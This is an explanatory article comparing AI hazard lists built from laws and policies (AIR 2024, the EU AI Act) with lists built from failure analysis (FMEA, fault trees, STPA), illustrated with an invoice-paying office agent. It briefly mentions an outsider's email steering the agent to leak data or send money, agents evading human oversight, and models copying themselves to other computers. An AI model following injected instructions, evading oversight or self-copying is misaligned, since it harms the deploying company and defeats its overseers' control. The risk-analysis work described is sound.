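# Deriving AI hazard lists from legal duties and from failure mechanisms

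## Hazard lists and the two ways of making them

A hazard list is an inventory of the ways a system can cause harm. Engineers have long kept such lists for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. People who build, test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now keep them too, and usually call them risk taxonomies. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies at 74 or more. The lists differ in length, vocabulary and the source of their entries. Some authors start from laws and company policies and ask what harm each rule is meant to prevent, while others start from the system and ask how it can fail.

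### What the lists are for

An evaluator can test only for named hazards, not for "safety" in general. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who audit AI systems at the company Eticas, show how to test for one entry on a hazard list, the leaking of personal data, and grade the result. They split the entry into mechanisms, the different ways a leak can come about. In one mechanism, disclosure, someone puts personal details into a model's context and the model later reveals them to another party. The team measures disclosure as the share of trials in which the planted details appear in the output, using three probes that press the model harder each time. They tried the method on published benchmark results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of leaking, 51% with one example and 84% with three. The worst result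 sets the grade, so the model got an E, the lowest on their scale.

The same entry includes one customer's data being shown to another customer, a mechanism they have not yet written a test for. Their record has an empty slot for that test, so a reader can see that nobody has checked. If the mechanism were not on the list, there would be no empty slot and the audit would look complete.

Auditors also use a hazard list to decide how much to examine. For software that screens job applicants, Galdon Clavell and colleagues would open the categories on bias, privacy, governance and transparency; for a self-driving car they would add reliability, security and agentic AI. A full assessment usually covers ten to thirty of their 70 subcategories. Benchmarks also depend on hazard lists. The consortium MLCommons built the safety benchmark described in *AILuminate* (2025) around a taxonomy of physical,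 nonphysical and contextual hazards, and the instructions for human annotators are based on it. The taxonomy covers hazardous content in a model's responses, so it would not cover a system that caused harm through an action while writing nothing objectionable.

Safety cases depend most heavily on hazard lists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965. In ordinary safety engineering, a team first identifies hazards, then assesses the risk of each one, controls it, monitors it and records what level of risk is acceptable. The later steps cover only the hazards that the team identified.

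Feakins and colleagues object that writers of safety cases for the most capable AI models tend to wait until the end of the process and argue that a model is safe to release because tests found no problem. They point out that aircraft engineers base their case on decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. If this criticism is fair, the hazard list matters more, because an argument that tests found no problem depends on the quality of the list used to choose those tests.

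When MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, announced a database of AI risks in 2024, Soroush Pour argued that without such a list it is "unclear what risks we should be looking for". Pour's company, Harmony Intelligence, evaluates AI systems and helped to build the database, so it has an interest in its use, but the point is hard to dispute. Curious testers and accidents do sometimes reveal unlisted hazards, but an auditor cannot plan on either.

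### Cause, hazard, harm and duty

A landlord rents out a flat with a gas heater. Rust opens a crack in the heater's casing, which is a cause. Carbon monoxide then collects in the bedroom. This is the hazard, a state of the system that can hurt someone but has not yet done so. If the gas poisons the tenant, the poisoning is the harm. The failure mechanism is the whole chain from damp air to rust to crack to leaking gas. The landlord has a legal duty to have a technician inspect the heater every year.

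A landlord can breach a safety duty without creating a hazard, and a hazard can arise even when the duty has been met. If a landlord skips the inspection of a sound heater, he breaches the duty but no gas escapes. Another landlord meets the duty by having the heater inspected in May, but it cracks in June and can leak gas.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the terms mean different things in the fields they come from. A risk is best understood as a rating that combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) defines it similarly, as "the magnitude and likelihood of harm". For example, carbon monoxide in a bedroom is a hazard, while one death a year in every hundred thousand flats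 would be a statement of risk.

Published hazard lists mix categories as well as terms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe catalogues that put "dataset bias", a mechanism, next to "discriminatory outcomes", a harm, and "lack of team diversity", a root cause. This makes tests harder to design, because the tester has to measure the harm, probe the mechanism and recommend a change to the root cause, and a flat list doesn't show which entry is which.

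Mixed entries also make lists harder to compare. One problem can appear three times, as a cause, a hazard and a harm, which makes a list seem to cover more problems than it does. A crosswalk, a table that matches one taxonomy's entries to another's, can pair a hazard with a duty as if they were equivalent. Galdon Clavell and colleagues refuse to mark their entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups as an exact match for a standard's requirement to carry out an impact assessment. The assessment is an activity that an organisation can complete while the harm of unequal outcomes continues.

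### Duty-derived and failure-derived lists

To make a duty-derived hazard list, an analyst extracts duties and prohibitions from laws and policies and states what each is meant to prevent. The best-known example for AI is AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risk types from government regulations and corporate policies. To make a failure-derived list, an analyst models a system and works out how it can fail, for instance part by part with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) or control action by control action with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

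Both procedures would find the carbon monoxide hazard. A reader of the gas safety rules can ask why they require a yearly inspection and conclude that the heater might leak gas. An engineer who checks the heater part by part would find the same hazard, and may also notice that the casing gets hot enough to set a curtain alight, even if no rule mentions it. But if the landlord charges tenants of one ethnic group more for the same heat, a reader of discrimination law would find the problem at once, while an engineer who models only the heater would miss it because nothing in the heater has failed.

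Some published lists resemble the failure-derived kind but do not come from a full analysis. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) groups hazards by aspects of the AI system itself. Under "agency", for example, it lists autonomy, situational awareness and persistence of intent. An assessor using this taxonomy considers what the system can do before asking which rule it might break. The taxonomy is not yet a list of failures, because entries such as autonomy are properties, and the assessor still has to work out how they lead to harm.

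The difference between the two methods matters most where the technology is new, as with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools over many steps with little human involvement. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Which kind of list is more likely to miss the hazards from agents and misalignment?

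A coverage gap is a hazard that exists, or appears on a reference list, but is missing from the list under study. Either method can leave one. Duty-derived lists can miss hazards because legislators mostly write duties about systems and harms they already know. An analyst working from failure mechanisms can only find failures of what is in the model of the system. If the analyst represents the AI system as a component that either works or breaks, the analysis will miss the case where it works very well towards the wrong goal.

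### An agent that pays invoices

A fair comparison applies both methods to the same system. Suppose a mid-sized company uses an office agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent is a language model with access to the accounts mailbox, the company's purchase order database, a bank interface and its own memory file.

When a supplier's email arrives, the agent reads it and the attached invoice. It looks up the purchase order the invoice refers to and compares the supplier, goods and amount on the two documents. If they match, the agent sends a payment instruction through the bank interface, and the bank transfers the money. If they don't, it writes back to the supplier or leaves the invoice for the finance staff. It then adds a note to its memory, perhaps that this supplier always bills in two instalments, and rereads its notes before handling the next invoice.

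The finance manager wrote the agent's instructions, can read its payment log and its memory file, and can switch it off. Nobody approves individual payments.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Finding gaps in a hazard list requires something to compare it with. Several coverage studies use the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database whose launch CSAIL announced in August 2024. Its makers searched more than 17,000 records, found 43 existing frameworks that classify AI risks and copied the individual risks into one table. The version history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) shows that they have kept adding to it.

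| Version | Frameworks in total | Risk entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1, August 2024 | 43 | about 770 |
| 2, December 2024 | 56 | about 300 more |
| 3, April 2025 | 65 | about 600 more |
| 4, December 2025 | 74 | about 200 more, for a total above 1,700 |

The additions are rounded and come to somewhat more than the total.

*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the two taxonomies used to sort the entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The Causal Taxonomy records who or what causes the risk (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Despite its name, it does not trace how a system comes to fail. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic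 and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, including one for misalignment, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". This taxonomy, too, mixes categories of different kinds: "environmental harm" is a harm, "competitive dynamics" is a cause, and an AI system's possession of dangerous capabilities is closer to a hazard.

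The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* reproduces a breakdown of the 1,612 entries in the database in spring 2025. The largest group, at 18%, is risks that humans cause on purpose after deployment. Risks that an AI system causes unintentionally after deployment make up another 15%. In about 9% of entries, an AI system causes harm as an expected result of pursuing a goal, and coders placed roughly half of the misalignment entries in this group. These percentages describe what authors have written about and don't measure how often the harms occur.

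The Repository's best-known finding, from its launch, is that the average framework mentioned only 34% of the subdomains, of which there were then 23. Nearly a quarter of the frameworks mentioned fewer than 20%, and MIT CSAIL reported that the broadest mentioned 70%. These figures need careful reading, because a framework about extreme risks is meant to be narrow and so scores low, and a passing mention counts as much as a chapter. Coverage has barely changed since then. In the December 2025 version, the median across 74 frameworks is 8 of 24 subdomains, which is unsurprising because 43 of the 74 are the original ones.

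Researchers now compare other material against the Repository. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) treats it as the main source for risks that researchers envision, as distinct from harms documented in news reports. MIT researchers working with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have matched more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks and other features, according to the centre's notice *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

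As a yardstick, the Repository lags behind new risks, because it includes a risk only after someone has published a framework that contains it. The team also left out non-English and single-sector frameworks. The 23 subdomains of August 2024 did not include multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) described a major update as a stretch goal for the following year. A subdomain for multi-agent risks came with the expansion to 65 frameworks, which dates it to April 2025.

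One of the added frameworks, Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, is devoted to multi-agent risks. It describes three main failure modes: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents collude where people want them to compete. In one of its examples, some driving models were trained on American conventions for yielding to an emergency vehicle and others on Indian conventions. They blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear it. A taxonomy measured against the 2024 version of the Repository could have scored 100% without including any risks of this kind. Even in the December 2025 version, only 7% of the frameworks mention multi-agent risks, while 49% mention misalignment.

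## Reading hazards out of legal duties

A law rarely lists hazards, so an analyst has to work them out from the duties it imposes. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes the method behind the AIR 2024 taxonomy, and one of the taxonomy's categories is enough to show each step.

### From a rule to an entry on a list

The analyst begins by choosing texts. AIR 2024 used government policies with at least some binding restrictions on generative AI, and AI developers' acceptable use policies, which state what people may not do with their models. The developer policies included OpenAI's 2024 usage policies and Google's policy for its Gemma models.

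The next step is to extract each duty, who owes it and when it applies. OpenAI's policy forbids users to provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. The user owes this duty, and it applies only when the review is missing. Google's policy forbids the unlicensed practice of any profession, such as law, medicine, accounting or finance. It also forbids misleading claims of expertise in areas such as government services.

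The analyst then asks what would go wrong if nobody obeyed the duty. In this case, someone might act on bad advice that no professional has checked. An analyst who omits the condition that no professional has checked the advice ends up listing "medical advice" as a hazard, although OpenAI's policy permits medical advice that a doctor has reviewed.

Next, the analyst merges duplicates. The two policies cover legal, medical and financial advice in different words, so AIR 2024 combined those entries. Only Google's policy mentioned accounting and government services, which became separate entries. Finally, the analyst arranges the entries in levels. AIR 2024 put the kinds of advice under "advice in heavily regulated industries". It grouped that category with automated decision-making and autonomous unsafe operation of systems under "operational misuses", which is part of "system and operational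 risks".

AIR 2024 mostly lists forbidden acts without stating the harm each prohibition is meant to prevent. That is enough for comparing policies, and it means coders don't have to guess at a drafter's motives. Testers also need to know the harm, because the same heading can cover both sound and dangerous medical advice.

### Prohibitions, performance duties and process duties

Some legal duties can be inverted into hazards almost word for word, while others yield no specific hazard. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains both kinds.

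Prohibitions work best for deriving hazards. The Act's newest prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator, they ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The hazard behind the first ban is a system that will produce a sexual image of a real person who has not agreed to it, and a tester could start writing test cases from that description.

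Even a prohibition can end up under a misleading category in a hazard list. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. AIR 2024 files this ban under "perpetuating harmful beliefs", a branch of hate and toxicity. A system could talk a confused pensioner out of his savings without expressing any harmful belief, so a tester who worked from the category name would probably miss it.

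A hazard derived from a prohibition also reflects the aims of whoever wrote the rule. Some entries in AIR 2024 come from Chinese rules against "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", and AIR 2024 says that enforcing these rules amounts to censorship. An analyst can easily restate such a rule as a hazard, but then has to decide whether what it forbids is a harm at all.

Performance duties require a system to reach some standard, and reversing them yields only vague hazards. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes recruitment tools and credit scoring, to be accurate, robust and secure. Reversing the accuracy requirement gives the hazard that the system makes mistakes. For an agent that pays invoices, this could mean misreading an amount, confusing two suppliers or paying the same bill twice. An analyst needs to know the task to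 identify these mistakes, and Article 15 cannot list them because it has to cover tasks as different as screening job applicants and controlling borders.

Article 14, on human oversight, is a little more helpful for identifying hazards. It requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system and intervene or interrupt it when necessary. A breach of this duty could mean a system that its operators cannot stop, which is a recognisable hazard and close to loss of control. The analyst still has to work out how operators might lose the ability to stop it.

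Process duties require an activity, so reversing one does not identify a specific hazard. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider who has not looked for risks breaches the law, but the overlooked hazards could be anything. An analyst cannot derive a hazard list from Article 9, because the article is itself an instruction to make one. The Eticas team ran into the same problem when they refused to match unequal outcomes to a required impact assessment.

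Article 9 does specify whose harm counts. The Act concerns people outside the company that provides the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) contrasts this with the definition of risk in international standards, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which concerns an organisation's own goals. A list that follows Article 9 would therefore leave out a company's loss of its own money, unless the loss also damaged someone's health, safety or rights. This is a large omission for an agent with access to a bank account.

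### What AIR 2024 contains

AIR 2024 draws on eight government policies and 16 company policies. The government policies are the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese texts. The company policies come from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and the team grouped them into 13 sets. The team went through every line by hand, without language models or summarising tools, because a model might have added risks that the texts did not contain.

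The result has four levels.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

The last group is so large because the team produced most of it by combining categories. For privacy, they paired every kind of violation with every type of sensitive data, which gave 72 entries. For discrimination, they paired discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, from race to occupation, which gave 60. Together these make up 132 of the 314 entries, or 42%. Each protected characteristic accounts for three entries, so including another would add three more, even if nobody had discovered a new way for an AI system to discriminate. The total of 314 is therefore a poor measure of how many different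 problems the texts contain.

Splitting also lengthens the list. Harassment has 11 entries, with "shaming" and "humiliation" listed separately, and no single company's policy covers more than six of them.

The fine divisions do help testers. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 5,694 prompts covering all 314 entries. It found that models which mostly refused to write hate speech about people's age often agreed to write it about their genes or occupation. A single test for "hate speech" could have hidden this difference. The paper also checked three earlier benchmarks against the 45 level-3 categories. The broadest covered 71%, and all three lacked automated decision-making, a hazard that EU, US and Chinese rules all address.

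AIR-Bench is less useful for agents. One prompt gives a model a client's credit score, income and debts and tells it to decide whether he gets a loan. A refusal earns one point, an ambiguous answer half a point, and a decision earns nothing, even with an ethical disclaimer. The final score is the share of outright refusals. But an invoice agent mostly gets requests it should carry out, and if it refused them all, no invoices would be paid. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark treats the model as the entire system, whereas a real system may have human oversight or other checks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the benchmark uses only single exchanges, and that its makers do not specify what risks might emerge outside institutional frameworks.

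### What the choice of texts does to the list

All 13 sets of company policies cover privacy violations and harassment, and more than ten cover attacks on computer security. Only six explicitly discuss risks from the autonomous unsafe operation of systems, the category closest to AI agents. The EU, US and Chinese government rules all mention this category, which partly makes up for the gap. DeepSeek and Baidu, the two developers in the study that serve mainland China, cover more than 90% of the categories in China's rules for generative AI services. Autonomous unsafe operation is one of the two they leave out, and their terms instead make users bear the risks of using the service. These counts describe policies from 2023 and 2024, when developers were mainly selling models that answered questions.

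A hazard's place on the list can also depend on a single text. No company policy covered the disempowerment of workers. The four entries on it, which include undue surveillance and worse jobs, came entirely from the US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An analyst rebuilding the list from rules now in force would have to find another source for these entries or drop them, even though the hazards remain.

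The hazard list also depends on which parts of a law the analyst reads. EU laws begin with recitals, non-binding passages that explain what the law is for. AIR 2024 found only seven level-3 categories in the AI Act's mandatory requirements, against 23 when recitals were included. The larger figure also covers the GDPR, so the two are not fully comparable. Recitals are still worth reading, because they often state the harm that the analyst would otherwise have to infer. Coders can also differ, even when they use the same 45 categories. For the Act's prohibited and high-risk categories, Zeng and colleagues counted 11 and AIR 2024 counted seven.

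AIR 2024's most important choice for agents and misalignment was to leave out the policies that some developers publish for deciding whether a new model is safe to release, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework. Under these policies, the developer measures what the model can do in areas such as biology and hacking, and uses the results to guide the decision. AIR 2024 focused instead on risks that companies legally prohibit, because these are the easiest to compare with binding government rules.

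This is a sensible way to compare prohibitions, but it removes one kind of hazard. An acceptable use policy binds the customer, so it mostly deals with people who misuse a model, while a scaling policy deals with the model itself. Hacking stayed on the list because use policies forbid customers to make malware, but no such rule kept the model's own autonomy there. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 scaling policies both covered the possibility of a model copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there. A ban on customer misuse does not cover this, because the model would be the one doing it. On autonomy, AIR 2024 kept only "autonomous unsafe operation", which concerns people who put a model in charge of something without adequate human control. The list therefore covers careless deployment but includes little about an agent with the wrong aims.

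The team excluded industry guidelines and checklists for a similar reason. Many of these discuss general faults such as hallucination, where a model generates made-up information, without tying those faults to particular uses. Readers would expect such documents to explain how models fail.

### Starting from the agent's actions

Nannini and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with what an agent does and looking for the laws that each action triggers. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, much more than on its internal design. An agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meetings may run on the same model, but the first falls under the Act's high-risk rules and the second has only transparency duties.

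Their method is to take every tool the agent can use and ask four questions about it:

- Does the tool process personal data? If so, the GDPR applies.
- Does it interface with a connected product, such as a smart meter? That brings in the Data Act.
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform? That brings in the Digital Services Act.
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine, energy or investment advice? Then the rules of that sector apply.

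Together, the answers map the relevant laws. Nannini and colleagues designed the map for compliance, so it lists only duties, and an analyst who wants hazards still has to derive them from the duties. But the map is much shorter than AIR 2024, is specific to one agent, and includes laws that were not written about AI.

This method misses any action that triggers no law. Suppose the invoice agent writes in its memory that a supplier always bills in two instalments. The note contains no personal data, and the memory file is not a connected product, a platform or a regulated service. The answer to all four questions is therefore no, even though the note may change how the agent treats every later invoice from that supplier.

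Nannini and colleagues discuss this problem elsewhere as behavioural drift. The AI Act requires a provider to show before release that a high-risk system meets the rules. A later change that the provider did not foresee can count as a "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment. An agent's choice among documented tools is not such a modification if the provider has tested and described it, but continued training on user data may be. The hardest case is gradual change that nobody planned, such as when an agent finds new ways to combine its tools, its memory alters its behaviour, or it develops strategies for evading oversight.

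Providers cannot test every sequence of tool calls in advance because, as Nannini and colleagues note, *k* tools over *n* steps allow up to *k* to the power of *n* sequences. Four tools over ten steps allow up to 1,048,576. They therefore want providers to save dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if its provider cannot trace this drift in behaviour.

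They wrote this in April 2026 and called it the current legal position. The start date for most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems has since changed to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The argument still seems sound, but for these systems it will have legal force only from that date. It never applied to agents outside the high-risk category.

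In a footnote relevant to misalignment, the same paper's authors, Nannini and colleagues, exclude from "full autonomy" any system that modifies its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control, which they call "the domain of science fiction". This definition excludes less than it first appears to, because in the main text they treat the evasion of human oversight as an observed behaviour and trace it partly to training that rewards a model for getting past its supervisors. Still, the footnote could lead a reader to think that the only worrying agent is one that changes its goals, when an agent can also have the wrong goal from the start and never change it.

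### A duty-derived list for the invoice agent

The first question is whether the AI Act treats the invoice agent as high-risk. For stand-alone systems, this depends on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas such as employment, policing and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive. Classification is based on the provider's intended purpose, and adding human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category. A provider also cannot avoid this classification by splitting a system into several linked agents, because the Commission would judge them as a whole.

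The nearest use in Annex III is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, which the European Commission describes as assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. The invoice agent instead checks whether the company owes money to a supplier. Many of the suppliers will also be companies, and a system that assesses only companies is outside this category. Adding a check for forged invoices would not change the result, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The agent could be high-risk if it looked into sole traders' personal finances before the company gave them credit. As described, it is probably not high-risk, and its ability to send money without anyone's approval does not affect this classification.

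So Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not apply. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover stand-alone software. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software products, but it deals with security against attack and may not cover an agent that runs purely as an online service. They conclude that no EU law requires such an agent to be safe in normal operation before it goes on the market.

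Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure when people deal with an AI system, and Nannini and colleagues extend this to people who receive an agent's emails. The GDPR applies because the mailbox contains names, addresses and the bank details of sole traders. The company that deploys the agent is responsible for complying, as the Spanish data protection authority confirmed in guidance on agents in February 2026. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages and leads to much the same hazard as the GDPR, so the two share one entry in the hazard list. The bank interface raises duties under payment services law, but these fall mainly on the bank.

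The four questions would not cover two other sources of duties. EU rules on late payment entitle a supplier to interest when a business pays late. The company will also have its own payment rules, here the requirement that the invoice and purchase order match. Company policies belong in a duty-derived list as much as laws do, and in this case they supply the hazard that probably worries the finance manager most.

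| Source | Duty | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Let people know that they are dealing with AI | A supplier's employee takes the agent's emails for a person's |
| GDPR and ePrivacy Directive | Keep personal data and messages confidential | The agent discloses one supplier's details to another |
| GDPR | Keep personal data no longer than necessary | Personal details stay in the memory file or logs indefinitely |
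| GDPR | Use personal data only for the stated purpose | The agent reuses details from invoices for an unrelated task |
| Spanish guidance on the GDPR | Do not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action without human oversight | An outsider's email steers the agent into revealing data or sending money |
| Cyber Resilience Act, if a vendor sells the agent as a software product | Secure the product and report exploited vulnerabilities | An attacker takes over the agent through a flaw in its software |
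| Late-payment rules | Pay suppliers on time | The agent leaves a valid invoice unpaid |
| The company's payment rules | Pay only when invoice and purchase order match | The agent pays an invoice that does not match |

Half of the eight entries concern disclosure or data handling, as one would expect from the texts. The entry about an outsider's email is the most useful for a tester because it describes a way the harm could come about. It is on a duty-derived list because engineers had already worked out how agents fail. Nannini and colleagues trace the rule behind it to the programmer Simon Willison, who identified a similar combination as the condition for stealing data through an agent. Meta adapted the idea as a security rule, and the Spanish authority then applied it to the GDPR.

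If the same agent were high-risk, the list would be longer. Article 12 requires logs, so one new hazard would be that the finance staff cannot reconstruct why the agent made a payment. Article 14 would add the hazard that they cannot interrupt the agent in time, and Article 15 the hazard that it misreads invoices too often. The argument about drift would add a memory file that gradually changes how the agent works. All four hazards are possible even though the agent is not high-risk. An analyst would do well to include them, but should mark them as borrowed from the Act, since the company has no duty under those articles to address them.

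Without the borrowed entries, the list gives no reason to check the memory file except to look for personal data. Suppose the agent has noted in that file that a supplier bills in two instalments, and a year later it pays a second "instalment" of a bill that the company had already settled in full. The last line of the table covers the wrong payment if somebody notices it, but the note that caused the error would still be in the file when the next invoice arrived.

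## Working hazards out from how a system can fail

An engineer working from the invoice agent's possible failures would check the memory file whether or not a rule mentions it. She could use FMEA, STPA or a fault tree, in which she works backwards from a harm.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe FMEA as six steps:

1. List the functions of each part, or the steps of a process.
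2. Name the failure modes, the particular ways in which each function or step can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that might reveal the failure and score detection, where 10 means that they would probably miss it.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and use it to decide which failures to deal with first.

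The function of the agent's memory file, for example, is to hold accurate notes about suppliers. One failure mode is a wrong note, such as the one about a supplier's two instalments. The agent might then mishandle later invoices, which might score 6 for severity. The cause, generalising from a single invoice, might score 4 for occurrence if it happens now and then. The finance manager can read the file, but a wrong note looks just like a correct one, so detection might score 8. The priority number is 6 × 4 × 8 = 192, out of a possible 1,000.

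Naming the failure modes takes the most imagination, so analysts use prompts. Rismani and colleagues considered whether each function could fail entirely, be done only in part, be overdone, or have an unintended result. A filter for sensitive records, for instance, might let all of them through, let some through, or remove harmless records as well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds prompts for AI systems in a version of the method called AI-FMEA. These include a tool that times out, a model that makes things up, and staff who don't know whom to tell about a problem.

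The priority number is usually criticised for multiplying scores that only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown. Suppose an outsider's email contains text that the agent follows as an instruction, and this failure scores 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection. The product is 135, so the failure ranks below the wrong note although it is much more severe. Raising its detection score by one point would add 27 to the product, while raising its severity from 9 to 10 would add only 15. The hazard list contains both failures whatever they score, but a team with time for only the top few entries would do better to sort by severity first.

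For agents, a bigger weakness of FMEA is that the analyst examines the parts one at a time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against FMEA for a study of AI coding agents because it is less suited to risks that come from how parts interact. Listing the steps of a process instead of the parts of a machine partly solves this, but the analyst still considers each step separately.

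### Fault trees

To draw a fault tree, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, the top event, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains the two basic symbols, the OR gate, which means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and the AND gate, which means all of them have to happen.

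Suppose the top event is that the agent pays a forged invoice in a given month. A forged invoice has to arrive and the matching check has to pass it, so these two events go under an AND gate. The check could pass the forgery because the agent misreads it, or because the forger has copied the details of a real purchase order. Those two causes go under an OR gate. The probabilities here are invented:

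| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A forged invoice arrives this month | 0.10 |
| The agent misreads it as matching | 0.02 |
| The forger has copied a real purchase order | 0.05 |

If the two causes under the OR gate are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.02 + 0.05 − (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.069. The probability of the top event is then 0.10 × 0.069 = 0.0069, or about one month in 145.

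Now the company adds a second language model to repeat the check. If the second model missed forgeries independently of the first, the probability would fall to 0.10 × 0.069 × 0.069, or about 0.0005. But a forger who has copied a real purchase order will get past both models, because the documents match. Only the misreadings can be independent, so the correct figure is 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02), or about 0.005, ten times the first estimate. NASA warns about such dependent events and advises analysts to include shared causes wherever identical active parts back each other up.

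An analyst must know the top event before drawing a fault tree, so the tree is better for explaining an entry on a hazard list than for discovering one. NASA says that a fault tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, so it is "not a model of all possible system failures". NASA also calls probabilities of one in a billion or lower fictitious, because they usually mean that the analyst has missed a more likely way for the same event to happen.

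In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object to the probabilities themselves. Using a failure probability means assuming that failures happen at random, which is reasonable for a valve that wears out but not for software, which does what its code specifies every time. The objection is weaker for language models, whose output varies from run to run. But the invoice agent's error rate also depends on who writes to it. A forger who learns which layouts it misreads will use them again, which would make the 0.02 in the table far too low.

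### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson and Thomas's alternative is STPA, in which the analyst treats safety as a control problem. She starts with losses, meaning anything the people involved would find unacceptable to lose. For the invoice agent, the company could lose money, suppliers could go unpaid, and the finance staff could lose track of what the company has paid.

She then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Four will do here:

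- H1: Money leaves the account that the company does not owe, or does not owe yet.
- H2: A supplier's valid invoice is overdue.
- H3: The account cannot cover the company's other payments.
- H4: The payment log does not show what really happened.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning individual parts of the system in it. An analyst who wrote "the memory file is wrong" at this stage would be naming a cause of a hazard, and might overlook the hazard's other causes.

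The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The finance manager controls the agent through its instructions and the off switch, and sees the results in the payment log and the memory file. The agent controls payments through the bank interface, which sends back confirmations.

The analyst considers four ways in which each command, or control action, could be unsafe. It might be (1) missing when needed, (2) given when it should not be, including in the wrong amount, (3) given too early, too late or in the wrong order, or (4) stopped too soon or continued too long. The fourth type applies only to continuous actions such as braking. Leveson and Thomas describe these four types as "provably complete". The analyst also has to state the context, since paying an invoice is the agent's job and is unsafe only in some circumstances,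 such as when the company has already settled the bill.

Finally, she writes loss scenarios that explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not be carried out. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) emphasizes the process model, a controller's internal picture of the system's state. If the picture is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still give the wrong command. Beginners tend to get stuck on the scenarios, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) introduced a more formal way to write them, which also helps reviewers find gaps.

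Leveson and Thomas illustrate the point with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on the legs detected the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected and the software had met its requirements, so an engineer looking for a broken part would not have found one.

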